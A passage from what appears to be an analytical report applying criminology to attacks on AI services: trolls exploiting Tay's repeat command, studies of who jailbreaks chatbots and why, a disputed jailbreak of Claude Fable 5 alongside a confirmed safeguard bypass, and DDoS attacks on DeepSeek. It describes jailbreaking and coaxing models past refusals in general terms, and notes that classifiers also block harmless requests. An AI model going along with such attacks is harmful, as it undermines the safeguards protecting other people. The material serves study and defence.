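Tay also gave offensive replies to people who weren't attacking it. A reporter for MIT Technology Review received a crude remark about Taylor Swift after merely doubting Tay's abilities. IEEE Spectrum says that Tay also absorbed some of the attackers' language and repeated it unprompted, and cites a reply that mentioned Hitler in answer to a harmless question about the comedian Ricky Gervais. Exploring Possibility Space, a blog, describes first believing something similar, then looking for cases where Tay had reused the attackers' text and finding none. It attributes the Gervais reply to an ordinary mistake by a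 program that recombines phrases from a large body of text. Nobody has counted Tay's offensive tweets, and such a count would be a poor measure of the number of attacks.

### What Microsoft had tested

Microsoft tested Tay before releasing it. Lee wrote that the company had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering" and carried out "extensive user studies with diverse user groups." It had also stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience." Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that the filters covered things such as vulgarity. Exploring Possibility Space found what looked like a prepared answer about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game world, so Microsoft had apparently anticipated at least one topic that trolls were likely to raise.

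Lee did not say who was in the diverse user groups. They may have varied in age, sex, race or taste, which helps show whether a chatbot bores or offends some of its audience, but a group can vary in all those ways and still include nobody who wants the chatbot to fail. People who join a company's study have usually agreed to help, know that the company is watching, and have no crowd to impress. Even a regular on /pol/ might behave well in such a study, because they would have no reward for misbehaving. A small study can also miss a rare type of attacker by chance.

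Microsoft could have expected ordinary rudeness from its testers. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, which found that people tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and treat them as stupid. Lee says the company had "prepared for many types of abuses" but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack." If that is accurate, Microsoft foresaw hostile users in general but not the vulnerability they would find.

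Exploring Possibility Space disputes even this description. Its author suspects that the repeat command was a developer's tool somebody forgot to remove, in which case routine quality control should have caught it without anyone having to imitate a troll. The author had no access to Tay's code and admits that this is a guess.

### Why XiaoIce had a quieter life

Microsoft had reason to be confident. XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in May 2014, had some 40 million users by Lee's count. Tay had 189,000 Twitter followers at the end of April 2016. Followers are only a rough stand-in for users, but XiaoIce clearly had far more exposure, perhaps two hundred times as much. If the same share of people had attacked each chatbot with the same success, successful attacks on XiaoIce would have been constant. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft "never saw anything like this" with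 its bots in China and Japan.

This record shows no scandal, but attacks may still have happened, because a hostile message in a private chat leaves no public trace unless somebody publishes it. The gap is still large enough to need explaining.

Neff and Nagy point to the audience and the platform. Twitter had a known culture of harassment and pranks, while the Chinese networks were less public. A public reply from Tay gave an attacker an immediate audience, so the platform could have created part of the motive as well as the opportunity. But the contrast is imperfect. XiaoIce also operated on Weibo, a Chinese network that resembles Twitter, and the /pol/ threads included screenshots of private chats with Tay on Kik and GroupMe, so private conversations could also reach an audience.

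Moderation and law are hard to separate in China, because the government requires platforms to remove forbidden material and sometimes punishes the people who post it. An American who got a chatbot to praise Hitler risked a suspended Twitter account at most. This difference is consistent with the idea that weak penalties encourage attacks. But Japan also protects free speech, and Microsoft's bot there had no comparable scandal, which suggests that law is not the main explanation.

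The last candidate explanation is design. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) explains that Microsoft built XiaoIce as a companion and tuned it for long-term engagement, measured by conversation length, which averaged 23 turns. People who confide in a chatbot over months have little reason to attack it. A contributor to a Harvard course site similarly suggests in *Tay* that a chatbot with a shared purpose, such as advancing AI research, might have attracted a smaller and better-behaved crowd. But XiaoIce, like Tay, was for idle chat, and Neff and Nagy describe it as similarly opinionated and often capricious. The repeat command may have mattered more than personality, because it would have made Tay easier to break if XiaoIce had no such command.

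Microsoft ran Tay's successor, Zo, in English from 2016 to 2019. It designed Zo to shut down conversations about politics and religion, and to leave if a user kept pressing. Zo's American users lived under the same laws as Tay's, yet Zo survived much longer, which suggests that the audience and the law were not enough by themselves to ruin a chatbot. However, Zo started on Kik instead of Twitter, so we can't tell whether the safer design or the less public setting contributed more to its survival.

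### Offenders, target and guardians

The motivated offenders apparently acted for amusement and attention. Exploring Possibility Space describes /pol/ as a board whose users like to provoke people and institutions they consider mainstream or politically correct, and a cheerful Microsoft chatbot that used a corporate version of youth slang fits that description well. Some users may also have believed the racist slogans they fed it. Nobody stood to make money. The board required no membership or real name, so its records contain almost no information about the participants' ages, skills or number, and the 315 replies could have come from far fewer people.

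Tay was an unusually suitable target for people who wanted to embarrass a famous company, though it held very little worth stealing. Technology websites announced its arrival, and anyone with a free Twitter account could write to it. It was easy to misuse from the start, and once the repeat command became public, misusing it took no skill.

Guardianship was weak mainly because it was reactive. Microsoft deleted racist tweets during the day, but only after other users had seen them and saved copies. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that a responsible developer should at least have had people monitor Tay for the first 24 hours. In their view, this would have kept the offensive tweets from the public, left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded, and removed the "large public stage" on which they performed.

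That would have required checking tweets before they went out. Tay posted about 6,000 an hour, so at ten seconds per tweet, Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers working without a break. Microsoft could have afforded this, though the delays would have made Tay less lively in conversation. Checking would also have weakened the motive for the attack, since pranksters have little reason to provoke tweets that nobody will see.

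### Foresight and hindsight

Miller and colleagues can claim more foresight than most of Tay's critics because they published warnings before the launch. In 2008 they argued that developers of artificial agents are not excused from responsibility because they didn't know how the agents would eventually behave. In 2011 they wrote that they preferred such agents to be "boringly predictable." They conclude that software which learns from the public is always vulnerable in this way, so Microsoft should have expected to be surprised by some failure, even if it could not have anticipated this particular one.

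This is a sound argument for caution, but it is limited as a forecast because it concerns how software changes, not who would attack Tay, how many people would do so or how soon. It may also be about the wrong weakness. If Exploring Possibility Space is right that the worst tweets came from a command to repeat text, a chatbot that learned nothing could have produced them.

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues proposed testing Tay on volunteers in a controlled setting. That would have spared the public, but volunteers are the same kind of cooperative people who had already found Tay pleasant. The test could have ended with another favorable result and a release on Twitter.

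Other critics blamed the design. Caroline Sinders, a designer whom Neff and Nagy quote, wrote that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw." The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, said that designers who don't ask how a product could hurt someone have failed. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues hold users responsible for what they wrote to Tay and Microsoft responsible for what Tay wrote. These criticisms came after the event, but they rest on Twitter's long record of harassment, which was already public knowledge. Like routine activity theory, they assume that there will be offenders.

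A careful forecaster in early March 2016 could therefore have predicted that some Twitter users would try to make Tay say vile things in public, and that they would share any success. Even the repeat command had a precedent. Exploring Possibility Space describes a similar command in ALICE, a well-known older chatbot, found after a reader recalled people abusing chatbots in the chatrooms of the 1990s. The forecaster could not reasonably have named the board, or known that people would discover Tay's command less than twelve hours after its first tweet, which was very soon by the standards of ordinary software.

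A prediction based on past attacks would have been reassuring, because the most relevant history Microsoft had was XiaoIce's almost two years of calm among tens of millions of users. Lee wrote that the company had wondered whether such an AI would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment." So Microsoft had noticed the cultural difference, but it was asking whether people would enjoy the chatbot.

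## The people who jailbreak chatbots, from ChatGPT onward

The motives and habits of chatbot jailbreakers are much better documented than those of the /pol/ users who attacked Tay, who left almost no information about themselves. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, many of the people who tried to break its rules posted their results under established usernames, and some agreed to talk to researchers. Other researchers have since surveyed ordinary users and searched millions of real conversations.

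### Twenty-eight early jailbreakers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 about how and why they tried to make language models misbehave. The researchers began with the most active participants in online discussions of the subject, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. During the interviews, which averaged nearly an hour, they asked people to share their screens and attack a model while describing what they were doing. The researchers explained their aims only at the end. They then labeled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. This method, grounded theory, builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen beforehand.

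The group of 28 included research scientists, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had PhDs, and 24 were men. Most attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One described losing an hour or two to a question that had begun as idle curiosity. Some treated it as a game with a set goal, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism. Others were worried about harm and wanted the public to see that companies had less control over their models than it appeared. Many mentioned the credit they got from other people online. Some worked on corporate red teams or in related research, and another said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this."

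Curiosity, recognition and the pleasure of a challenge also appear in Edwards and colleagues' list of computer criminals' motives. The interviewees had little reason to fear the consequences. Only one reported any negative feedback, a complaint that publicizing jailbreaks would make them more popular. In the deterrence formula given earlier, S, the personal penalty for getting caught, was close to zero for them and may have been negative. Attacks also took little time. Most of the interviewees who did not jailbreak models professionally spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each one.

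Inie and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is non-malicious, but their sample was unlikely to include malicious jailbreakers. They looked for people who shared jailbreaks openly, and a fraudster has good reason not to post in public or accept a video call from a researcher. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviewees came from a small circle, which one of them estimated had about a dozen active people on Twitter. The last interviews added little to the themes, but this suggests only that the researchers had covered the motives within that circle. The study may also exaggerate how male the circle was, because only four of the twelve women and other non-male people they approached agreed to take part.

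### The accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a wider population. They collected 15,140 prompts (the text a user gives a model) posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The researchers traced jailbreaks to 803 accounts, and 632 of those accounts (79 percent) had shared only one.

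Twenty-eight accounts kept producing jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. That is roughly 250 jailbreaks, so about 3.5 percent of the accounts may have supplied about 18 percent of the total. The most prolific account shared 36 over 250 days.

Far fewer people post jailbreaks than might use them. Reddit's main forum for jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected there came from only 183 accounts. The other members may have copied the jailbreaks, read them for amusement or ignored them.

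Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities," which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than groups of people. Most had fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller clusters typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt a jailbreak once it has proved effective, much as Twitter users copied the repeat command that broke Tay. But some jailbreakers on Discord asked others not to post certain prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and one cluster of such prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

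### How often ordinary users try

Most people who use chatbots never post a jailbreak, so public forums cannot show how common jailbreaking is. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked whether respondents had ever tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give, avoiding the word "jailbreak," which many people would not apply to their own behavior.

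A quarter of the respondents, 231 people, said they had jailbroken a chatbot. About half of these had done it only once. Roughly equal numbers did it for entertainment, to test the chatbot's limits and to get information, and some gave more than one reason. One respondent did it because the chatbot would not describe a gory scene for a book they were writing. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

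Most respondents had never had a chatbot refuse a request. Among the 338 who had and who answered the follow-up question, 68 percent had tried to get around the refusal. This suggests that how many people attempt a jailbreak depends heavily on how often the chatbot refuses. A company that makes its model more cautious could therefore record more attempts from the same users.

Women made up 42 percent of the sample but only 26 percent of those who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But Grosse and Ebert could not reliably predict who would try, even with a statistical model that combined age, gender, education, self-rated skill and other characteristics.

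Records of real conversations don't depend on users' memories, but researchers have to infer what users were trying to do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. It counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software rated the user's text as toxic, and as a successful one if the software also rated the model's text as toxic. By this measure, 110,229 conversations, or 5 percent, were attempts, and about a third of those succeeded. Because the measure ignores intent, it can count an angry user who swears at the chatbot and miss someone who asks politely for help with a crime.

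Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, took about 19,700 real prompts from 2023 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their transcripts. The team ran the prompts through a different model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic answers. Only 54 were jailbreaks, or 0.3 percent of all the prompts. This is a minimum, because the team did not read prompts that produced harmless answers and was mainly looking for jailbreaks that people can reuse with any forbidden request. Still, more than 95 percent of the prompts that produced toxic answers were not jailbreaks by this standard, so Creo and colleagues' figure probably includes a great many conversations that most people would not call attacks.

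| Study | What it counted | Share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly users who had ever tried to get a refused answer | 25% of people | Includes people who thought their request was reasonable |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations with toxic text from the user | 5% of conversations | Ignores what the user wanted |
| Piet and colleagues | Prompts that contained a jailbreak | At least 0.3% of prompts | Misses attempts that produced harmless answers |

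These figures are compatible because they measure different things. A quarter of users may have tried jailbreaking at some point, even if very few of their prompts are attempts. None of the figures measures attack intensity.

Counting users instead of conversations could change the estimates a great deal. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that fiction makes up 34 percent of the WildChat conversations it examined, but only 7.1 percent when each user contributes a single conversation, because a few people wrote enormous amounts. If toxic conversations were equally concentrated, Creo and colleagues' 5 percent would fall to about 1 percent. Nobody seems to have published a per-user figure for jailbreaks, and it would be hard to calculate from WildChat, which identifies users only by a hashed IP address and rough location. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats its user-level results from WildChat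 with caution for this reason. It also found huge spikes in the later data from what looked like automated use.

Creo and colleagues also compared ordinary users with a specialist group more interested in breaking models, which included participants in events at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. They measured properties of messages such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Attempted jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and most differences between the specialist and ordinary groups were small or negligible. The largest differences were between the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON participants. Even in the specialist collections, most of the conversations the researchers read were not attacks. Users were often asking general-knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do.

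Creo and colleagues' method is too weak to support their inference that human jailbreakers have reached a natural ceiling of sophistication. They identified jailbreak attempts by toxic language, so they may have shown mainly that rude messages are no more complex than polite ones. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that people had labeled as jailbreaks and found them about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. Dedicated jailbreakers apparently put more work into their messages than Creo and colleagues' comparison suggests.

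### Whether new models attract more attempts

The available evidence mostly suggests that the wider population of jailbreakers does not concentrate its attempts around the release of new models, as it would if novelty attracted attacks. Shen and colleagues found fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, ChatGPT's first full month, and the number grew as ChatGPT became popular. However, people also needed time to set up places to share jailbreaks, and the earliest prompts from Reddit's main jailbreaking forum date from February 2023. Screenshots of jailbreaks were already circulating on Twitter, which Shen and colleagues did not search.

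On FlowGPT, a website where users had to say which model their prompt was for, about 90 percent of jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and less than 3 percent were for GPT-4, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-3.5 was free in ChatGPT, while GPT-4 generally required a subscription. This fits the argument that attackers target the systems with the most users. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 drew more attacks per user, because it also had far more users.

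Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat barely changed from month to month, even when OpenAI updated its models. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to an update, and mostly stayed that way. So users did not send noticeably fewer toxic messages when the model became safer, or more when a new version came out. But an update to an existing model gets much less attention than a major launch, so this is weak evidence of what happens at a launch.

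Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks changed slowly during 2023. A detector they trained on the first month's examples missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Most of their examples came from a simulation based on users' votes on a jailbreak website, so the result reflects which jailbreaks were popular rather than how often people used them.

The most dedicated jailbreakers, however, move on to new models quickly. The prolific Discord user in Shen and colleagues' data soon adapted jailbreaks written for GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Inie and colleagues report that whenever a major technology company released a new language model, people published its failures "within hours". These models had almost none of the quiet period that ordinary software often has after its release.

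Updates also gave the dedicated group a reason to write new jailbreaks. Shared jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI introduced more capable versions of ChatGPT with better security. After the November update, 71 percent of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. Allodi and colleagues described the same incentive for attackers of ordinary software. On this account, a new version matters to these people partly because it stops their existing jailbreaks from working.

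### The claim about Claude Fable 5

A launch in June 2026 shows how quickly regular jailbreakers respond and how hard it can be to establish what they have achieved. On June 9, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as more capable than any model the company had previously made generally available. When a user asks about certain sensitive topics, such as cybersecurity, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Within days of the release, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on the social network X that they had "liberated" Fable 5.

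According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny published several screenshots and what were supposedly the model's internal instructions. Anthropic replied that Pliny had not broken its safety systems. It said some answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information already available to the public. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material.

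Anthropic acknowledged that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and called this a longstanding weakness of nearly all language models. But the company's main protection against the most dangerous uses is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers. Pliny's screenshots do not show that these classifiers failed. Anthropic's denial is not conclusive either, because the company was judging its own product.

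The episode is easy to misremember because of a separate report that week. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the White House's report on the bypass at Anthropic's request. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she described it as "the model working as intended" for defensive work.

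Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction against cyberattacks "was bypassed within days." The evidence supports a narrower claim, since it consists of one disputed report by a hobbyist and one confirmed bypass that gave access to routine security work. On June 30, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

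The timing of Pliny's claim matters more to the novelty hypothesis than whether the claim was true, because a failed attack is still an attempt. The timing fits the hypothesis, but it fits other explanations equally well. Fable 5 was famous as well as new, and Anthropic had said it tested the model extensively to make sure people could not easily jailbreak it, which may have made the model more attractive to someone who enjoys a challenge.

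Fable 5's return on July 1 could have helped show whether novelty or publicity attracts jailbreakers, because the model was by then three weeks old but had been the subject of a dispute with the US government. If it drew as many jailbreak attempts per user as in June, that would point to publicity as the reason, although an improved classifier also gave jailbreakers something new to beat. Anthropic's account of the return does not give the number of attempts in either period.

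A developer releasing a prominent model can therefore expect a few experienced people to attack it almost immediately, and at least one of them to announce success. The announcement is not proof of a breach, or a sign of how many ordinary users will follow. Even a false claim may benefit the person who makes it, because it can attract attention before anyone has checked it.

### Whether "offender" is the right word

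Criminology's word "offender" seems too harsh for many jailbreakers. Grosse and Ebert suggest that most of their respondents were closer to "exploring a new technology," and few people would call the respondent with the gory scene a criminal. Breaking a company's terms of use is often legal, and members of a company's own red team don't even break its rules.

A refusal is also poor evidence that the user asked for something forbidden. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Someone who works around such a refusal has defeated a safeguard, and the company would count this as a minor jailbreak. But that person may have done nothing the company wanted to prevent, so calling them an "offender" blames them for the software's caution.

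Calling these people offenders could also lead a company to respond badly. Deterrence makes sense against people who mean harm, but curious users who publish what they find give developers useful information. Inie and colleagues note that the accounts of a few prominent jailbreakers became a resource for developers. If a company frightened these users into silence, it would learn less about its model's weaknesses, while people with criminal aims would still have a reason to look for them.

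There is still a good case for keeping the word. Routine activity theory sets motives aside, and someone who jailbreaks a model for fun adds as much to the attack volume as someone who does it for money. A published jailbreak also works equally well for a reader with worse intentions. The Discord users who kept their prompts private to avoid detection had noticed a guardian and adjusted to it, as offenders do in rational choice theory.

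The word "attacker" works better as a label for someone's role in an attack than for a kind of person. A forecast of how many attempts a system will face can count everyone who tries, whatever their motives, but the response to an attempt should depend more on what it could do to other people. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues argued that a rude answer matters little if only the person who provoked it sees it, and much more if the chatbot is insulting strangers in public.

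Anthropic's draft scale similarly rates jailbreaks by how much new capability they provide, how many different harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain them. The finder's motive is not among the criteria, so a hobbyist who posts a powerful jailbreak for fun could cause a more serious incident on this scale than a criminal who finds a weak one.

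## DeepSeek, January 2025: attacks on a suddenly famous service

The people who attacked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025 tried to stop its service from working, whereas Tay's attackers wanted offensive tweets and jailbreakers want forbidden answers. They used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which send a service so much traffic from so many machines that it cannot respond to its ordinary users. Late in the month, some of the traffic came from botnets, which are networks of devices, such as home routers and security cameras, that somebody has secretly infected and can command together.

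The case helps separate novelty from publicity because DeepSeek became famous some time after its releases. The company released V3, a general-purpose model, on December 26, 2024, and R1, a model that reasons step by step, on January 20, 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to build. Public attention peaked about a week after R1's release, when DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's App Store and technology shares fell.

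### The timeline

Two Chinese security companies published dates for the attacks. XLab, a laboratory at Qi An Xin, gave its findings to the state-run newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025). NSFOCUS, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, listed the start of each wave to the second in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek (2025) also kept a public log of its outages.

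The website visit figures are estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb, reported in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*, The Decoder and TechDash's *DeepSeek nears top 100 global websites with over 280 million visits*. Sources differ by a day on when the app reached first place. Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* gives January 26, and Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) gives January 27 for the US store.

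The table uses Beijing time, which is 13 hours ahead of New York in winter. DeepSeek announced its limit on sign-ups at 12:19 am on January 28, which was still the morning of January 27 in the United States.

| Date | DeepSeek | Daily visits | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25–29 | Releases V3 (December 26) | 0.3 million, rising to 1 million | |
| January 3–13 | Releases its app (January 10) | | Suspected light attacks on five days |
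| January 20 | Releases R1 | | One wave against the chat service, at 11:21 pm |
| January 22–24 | | 6.2 million on January 24 | Attacks every day |
| January 25 | | 8.2 million | Two waves |
| January 26 | Reaches first place in the App Store | | One wave |
| January 27 | Service falters from 9:33 pm | | One wave at 6:09 pm, and a surge in attacks that are harder to filter |
| January 28 | Limits sign-ups at 12:19 am | 49 million | Peak from 3 to 4 am, then two more waves in the afternoon |
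| January 30 | | | Two botnets join, at 1 and 2 am |

### Release or fame

V3's release seems to have drawn few attacks. The first suspected attack came eight days later, when DeepSeek's daily visits had already tripled since Christmas. The early January attacks are also the least certain in the record. XLab saw many requests reaching DeepSeek through proxies (intermediary computers) and thought they were probably attacks, but people outside China trying a new Chinese chatbot may also connect through proxies.

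The best evidence that novelty attracts attackers comes from the evening of January 20. XLab listed no attacks from January 14 to 19, and then NSFOCUS recorded a wave on the day DeepSeek released R1. The app did not reach first place until six days later, so mass fame cannot explain the timing, but attention from specialists might. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) describes engineers comparing R1 with American models on message boards, and people discussing it at the World Economic Forum in Davos, before the wider public took notice. We cannot tell from one wave of attacks whether the attacker cared that R1 was new or that people were talking about it.

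The timing of the attacks fits publicity better than novelty as the main attraction. Attacks drawn mainly by novelty should have been heaviest around R1's release on January 20 and then faded. Instead they grew, and the botnets joined ten days after the release. DeepSeek released another model, Janus-Pro, on January 28, but the Chinese security company 360 dated the heavier attacks from about noon the day before.

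Fraudsters who imitated DeepSeek also seem to have followed its fame. ChainCatcher's *Warning*, relaying a Hong Kong newspaper's account, reports 2,650 counterfeit DeepSeek websites and dates the start of their mass registration to January 26. The app reached first place that day, whereas V3 had been out for a month and R1 for six days. These sites exploited DeepSeek's name rather than its service, so they are not part of the attack volume. They are still useful evidence because ordinary users would not have created them by accident.

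The timeline therefore supports the weak prediction about publicity, that attention raises attack volume. The strong prediction, that attention raises attack intensity, is harder to test. Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) reports that XLab observed over 100 times as many attack commands on January 30 as on January 28. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Surpasses Google’s Gemini in User Traffic, Research Shows* (2025) reports that daily visits from the United States fell from 4.9 million to 2.4 million over roughly the same period. So attacks per visitor appear to have risen greatly.

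That comparison is unreliable. The outages and the limit on sign-ups may have kept visitors away, and a hundredfold increase in commands could come from one person ordering an attack. The formula for attack volume also depends on attackers being a share of a system's users, but someone who hires a botnet doesn't need to use the chatbot. For this kind of attack, it makes more sense to estimate how likely a service is to attract a paying attacker in a given week, and how that likelihood changes when the service becomes famous.

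Answering that would require data on many services, most of them obscure. One of the two botnets, RapperBot, also attacked the social network X on March 10, 2025, and XLab's *Botnets Never Die* gives DeepSeek and X as examples of important platforms that RapperBot attacked during "hot periods." X had been online since 2006, so its novelty can't have been the reason for the attack. But RapperBot attacked more than a hundred targets a day, and most of them cannot have been famous, whereas we hear about the attacks on DeepSeek and X because those services were.

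### How much of the disruption was an attack

A rush of ordinary users can also overload a service. DeepSeek's daily visits rose sixfold between January 25 and January 28. In Raywood's *DeepSeek Faces Down Attack Upon Launch*, Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, said that DeepSeek might have had too little capacity and presented the failure as a cyberattack. A company has an obvious reason to blame an attack rather than its own lack of capacity. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that DeepSeek did not respond to questions about where the attacks came from.

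Some of the timing supports Kolochenko's suspicion. The service began to falter at 8:33 on a Monday morning in New York, after a weekend in which Americans had downloaded the app in huge numbers. XLab's peak, from 3 to 4 am in Beijing, was mid-afternoon on the American East Coast. XLab took this as a sign that the attackers might be targeting DeepSeek's overseas service, but many Americans were also awake then and curious about the app. The main attack type on January 27 and 28 imitated normal users, which makes attack traffic especially hard to tell apart from real demand. Pandagle's *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* reports that DeepSeek had also suffered an outage on January 14, a day for which XLab listed no attack.

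Even so, ordinary use cannot explain all of the traffic. The waves that NSFOCUS recorded consisted mainly of traffic bounced off other people's servers, which chatting with a bot does not produce, and XLab observed the botnets receiving commands to attack. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* offers the most plausible account, that growth had already brought DeepSeek's computers close to their limit and the attacks then overloaded them. How much each contributed is unknown, and the published measurements are little help. NSFOCUS's *US Officials Claim to Have Gained Control of the RapperBot* gives a peak of 139,405 connection requests in a day, which would be trivial next to 49 million visits, so the figure presumably covers only part of the attack.

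### Rivals and states

XLab's experts told Global Times that the attackers' motives could include commercial competition, theft of technology, or a foreign government's wish to hold back Chinese industry. NSFOCUS wrote of a "geopolitical game." These companies had real data, but they interpreted it in the same week that the White House called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American AI. A story about foreign sabotage also suited both the newspaper and firms that sell protection.

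There was little evidence that a state or a corporate rival was behind the attacks. NSFOCUS traced 20 percent of the attack infrastructure to the United States, 17 percent to the United Kingdom and 9 percent to Australia. DDoS attackers use other people's machines, so these locations don't identify who ordered the attacks. NSFOCUS was also impressed that the attackers kept up when DeepSeek moved to a new network address. But anyone can look up a public website's address, so keeping up shows that the attackers were paying attention and isn't evidence that they had a government's resources.

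Xiao Xinguang, the chairman of the security company Antiy, went further and told 郭 and 马, in *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, that the attacks clearly had a political background. Xiao pointed out that RapperBot's code had American cultural references and that the other botnet, HailBot, displayed the words "hail china mainland," apparently to frame China. Xiao acknowledged that the people behind such botnets were hard to trace. At best, these clues are evidence about the programmers, who may not share the politics of whoever ordered an attack.

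XLab saw the attacks on DeepSeek as part of a pattern that included *Black Myth: Wukong*, a hit Chinese video game. A botnet called AISURU attacked the game's distribution platforms in August 2024. Later findings about both botnets make the pattern look less political. XLab's researchers wrote in APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) that AISURU went quiet in September and soon returned to make money. On his site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs identified AISURU's operator as a 21-year-old in Brazil.

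RapperBot turned out to be a small business too. After the attack on X, Qi An Xin suggested that the botnet might have support from large organizations or even a state (Global Times, *Musk's X outage linked to same botnet that targeted DeepSeek*, 2025). Five months later, American investigators searched the Oregon home of Ethan Foltz, aged 22. According to the criminal complaint, Foltz admitted building and running RapperBot and splitting the profits equally with a partner known only as "Slaykings." Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026) reports that he signed an agreement in August 2026 to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. The botnet had also attacked the US Defense Department, so it is very unlikely to have been an American government weapon, though a government could still have been a customer.

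### Extortionists and attention seekers

The usual behavior of RapperBot's customers is the best clue to motive. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the botnet's most frequent and lucrative customers extorted online businesses, including many gambling operations based in China. CyberInsider describes a demand for $9,000 in cryptocurrency after a prolonged attack. XLab found copies of the botnet's software containing an offer to leave a victim alone permanently for $5,000.

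Extortion is therefore the most likely motive for RapperBot's part in the attack. A company that has just become famous, and whose servers are already struggling, has a lot to lose from another day offline. But this motive is an inference from the botnet's other customers. NSFOCUS and Global Times mention no ransom demand in their accounts, though a victim might not disclose one. Extortion through RapperBot also cannot explain the waves before January 30, which other people may have launched.

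Attention is a less convincing motive for the attacks on DeepSeek, because NSFOCUS and Global Times mention no claim of responsibility, and an attack that nobody claims brings little fame. By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a pro-Palestinian group called Dark Storm Team claimed responsibility for the attack on X. Even a claim like this may not identify who was behind an attack, since the group that takes credit, the customer who pays and the owner of the botnet may all be different people.

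### What a hired botnet says about motive

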